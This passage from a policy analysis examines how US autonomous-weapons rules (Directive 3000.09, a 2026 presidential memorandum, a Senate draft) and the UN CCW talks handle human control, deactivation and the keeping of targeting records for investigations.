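**Traceability** requires that the people responsible understand the technology adequately and that its data sources, design procedures and documentation be open to audit.

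Most fully autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The exceptions include supervised defences that protect bases and crewed vehicles from sudden attacks, a category that probably includes Patriot batteries.

The lost-communications rule depends on what counts as a selected target, and the directive lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm after a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the swarm may then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. An operator could decide if the link were working, but if it is lost, the software has to apply an answer its designers chose in advance.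 The directive does not specify what that answer should be.

The traceability rule is also limited because it concerns how engineers built the system. A drone could have perfect design documents and no log of its last flight. A separate Pentagon instruction requires the services to investigate accidents and keep records of them. But an attack on the wrong target may not involve an accident, and Directive 3000.09 does not expressly require a record of what the software detected before the weapon fired.

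### The order to update it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) justifies this by arguing that earlier administrations slowed the military's adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors kept fielding autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, adds that annual reviews will help policy keep up with the technology.

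Along with speed, the memorandum requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action. This definition is sound but hard to apply to a drone that flies without a communications link. An updated directive would have to exempt such weapons, restrict them or treat limits set before launch as a form of control. The memorandum also bars any company from keeping the ability to disable a system that troops depend on, so a manufacturer could not keep its own emergency off switch.

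It has much less on finding out what went wrong. It defines "AI incident response" to include detecting and analysing malfunctions and attacks, but none of its other public provisions use the term. A classified annex may go further.

A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rushed update, warning that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He added that such an incident might cause a host country to restrict US bases or flights, which could give an adversary a reason to provoke one by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. Gallego asked how the Pentagon would prevent this, whether it had briefed allies, and who was responsible for limiting civilian harm.

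If an adversary provoked such an attack, the US would need evidence to distinguish spoofing or intrusion from an ordinary malfunction. None of the letter's six questions is about the logs that could provide that evidence.

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by late November, so the 2023 edition remains the latest public text.

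On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. Weapons would have to allow supervision, intervention or termination, include fail-safes that enable manual control, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one repository.

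For American weapons, investigators could use such records to answer the question that those at Zaporizhzhia had to investigate by examining circuit boards and code. An explosive drone would have to transmit its records before impact, though. The manual-control clause is similarly hard to apply to drones that have no communications link. Near misses are useful because the evidence usually survives them, and a repository might have helped investigators connect the two engine failures in border drones, in 2004 and 2006, before the second ended in a crash.

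### The Geneva talks

CCW members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts spent 30 days in formal meetings drafting elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported just afterwards that the text was not yet public.

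GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), an earlier draft dated 18 December, would prohibit using a lethal autonomous weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. Under the draft, states "should" limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should also ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in good time, or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A later clause is firmer, saying that states "must" have effective internal means to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of the laws of war.

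The final version may differ on both points. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). France listed the practical implementation of accountability, which might cover investigations, among the matters that still needed work. It did not mention deactivation.

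The September text is clearer in its description of the weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, the experts' chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained on their last day that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended it for. A weapon counts as autonomous if it looks for any object in a category, but not if it pursues a particular formation its users have identified.

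The chair's reading would make some investigations easier. Investigators could classify the last section's hypothetical drone from its code alone, because it has the ability to search for a target whether or not its crew chose the "search" setting. They would need its mission file or log only to establish what happened in a particular attack.

In November 2026 the full CCW review conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" that leaves a binding treaty possible, according to Anews. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* cites a report by the Swiss broadcaster RTS that a majority wanted binding rules and that the US and Russia opposed them. Delegates chose the word "develop" because some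 countries objected to "negotiate". NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) notes that the decision creates no new restrictions.

Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate a treaty on the basis of the experts' text, including 66 of the CCW's 128 parties. In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. Austria argued in September that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the remaining disputes, and that separate national interpretations would weaken the law. A working paper by the ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature. That limit would rule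 out sending an autonomous drone to search for targets at an ordinary petrol station, even one supplying an army.

Russia's delegate replied that existing law applies in full, that there was no convincing case for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. He wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control. The US asked in September for more time to work out how existing rules apply, and suggested that states voluntarily share their practices. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the US had earlier disputed that "human judgment and control" was a settled legal standard, because governments understand the term differently. Turkey accepted the experts' text only as a technical reference that created no new obligations, and opposed using it as a step towards a binding treaty.

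Russia is right that attacking civilians is already illegal, whether a person or a machine chooses the target. Its argument is much weaker on how to prove what happened. The Geneva Conventions require states to search for people suspected of grave breaches, but do not require armed forces to log what a weapon's software detected. A binding treaty based on the December draft would not fully solve this problem either, since a state could set up an investigating office and still use drones that record nothing.

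### Duties to stop and duties to keep evidence

Among these texts, duties to prevent or end uncontrolled action are older and more exact than duties to preserve evidence.

| Text | Preventing or ending uncontrolled action | Preserving evidence | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hague Convention VIII (1907) | Yes, within an hour for drifting contact mines | No | Binding on its parties |
| Amended Protocol II (1996) | Yes, with failure rates | Yes, records of where and when forces laid mines | Binding on its parties |
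| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Yes | Design documents, with no express duty to log attacks | Pentagon policy |
| Presidential memorandum (2026) | Yes, in general terms | No, in the public text | US executive policy |
| Senate committee draft (2026) | Yes | Yes, targeting records and an incident repository | Proposed law |
| CCW draft (December 2025) | Yes, as a "should" | Partly, through a duty to investigate | Superseded draft |
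| CCW decision (November 2026) | No | No | Two-year mandate |

Only Amended Protocol II and the Senate draft clearly contain both duties, and of the two, only the Senate draft deals with why a weapon attacked. The CCW draft only implies the second duty, since an effective investigation needs evidence but the text does not require anyone to record or keep it.

The two duties can also conflict. Under the CCW draft, a state could meet its duty to stop runaway weapons by fitting a drone with a self-destruct charge. If the drone attacked a bus and then blew itself up, the explosion could destroy the log that investigators needed. Self-deactivation would preserve more evidence, but it would also leave more of the drone for an enemy to collect. A rule could allow self-destruction only if the drone had already sent its targeting record to base or carried it in a part built to survive the charge.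 Only the second option would work for a drone that flies without a communications link.
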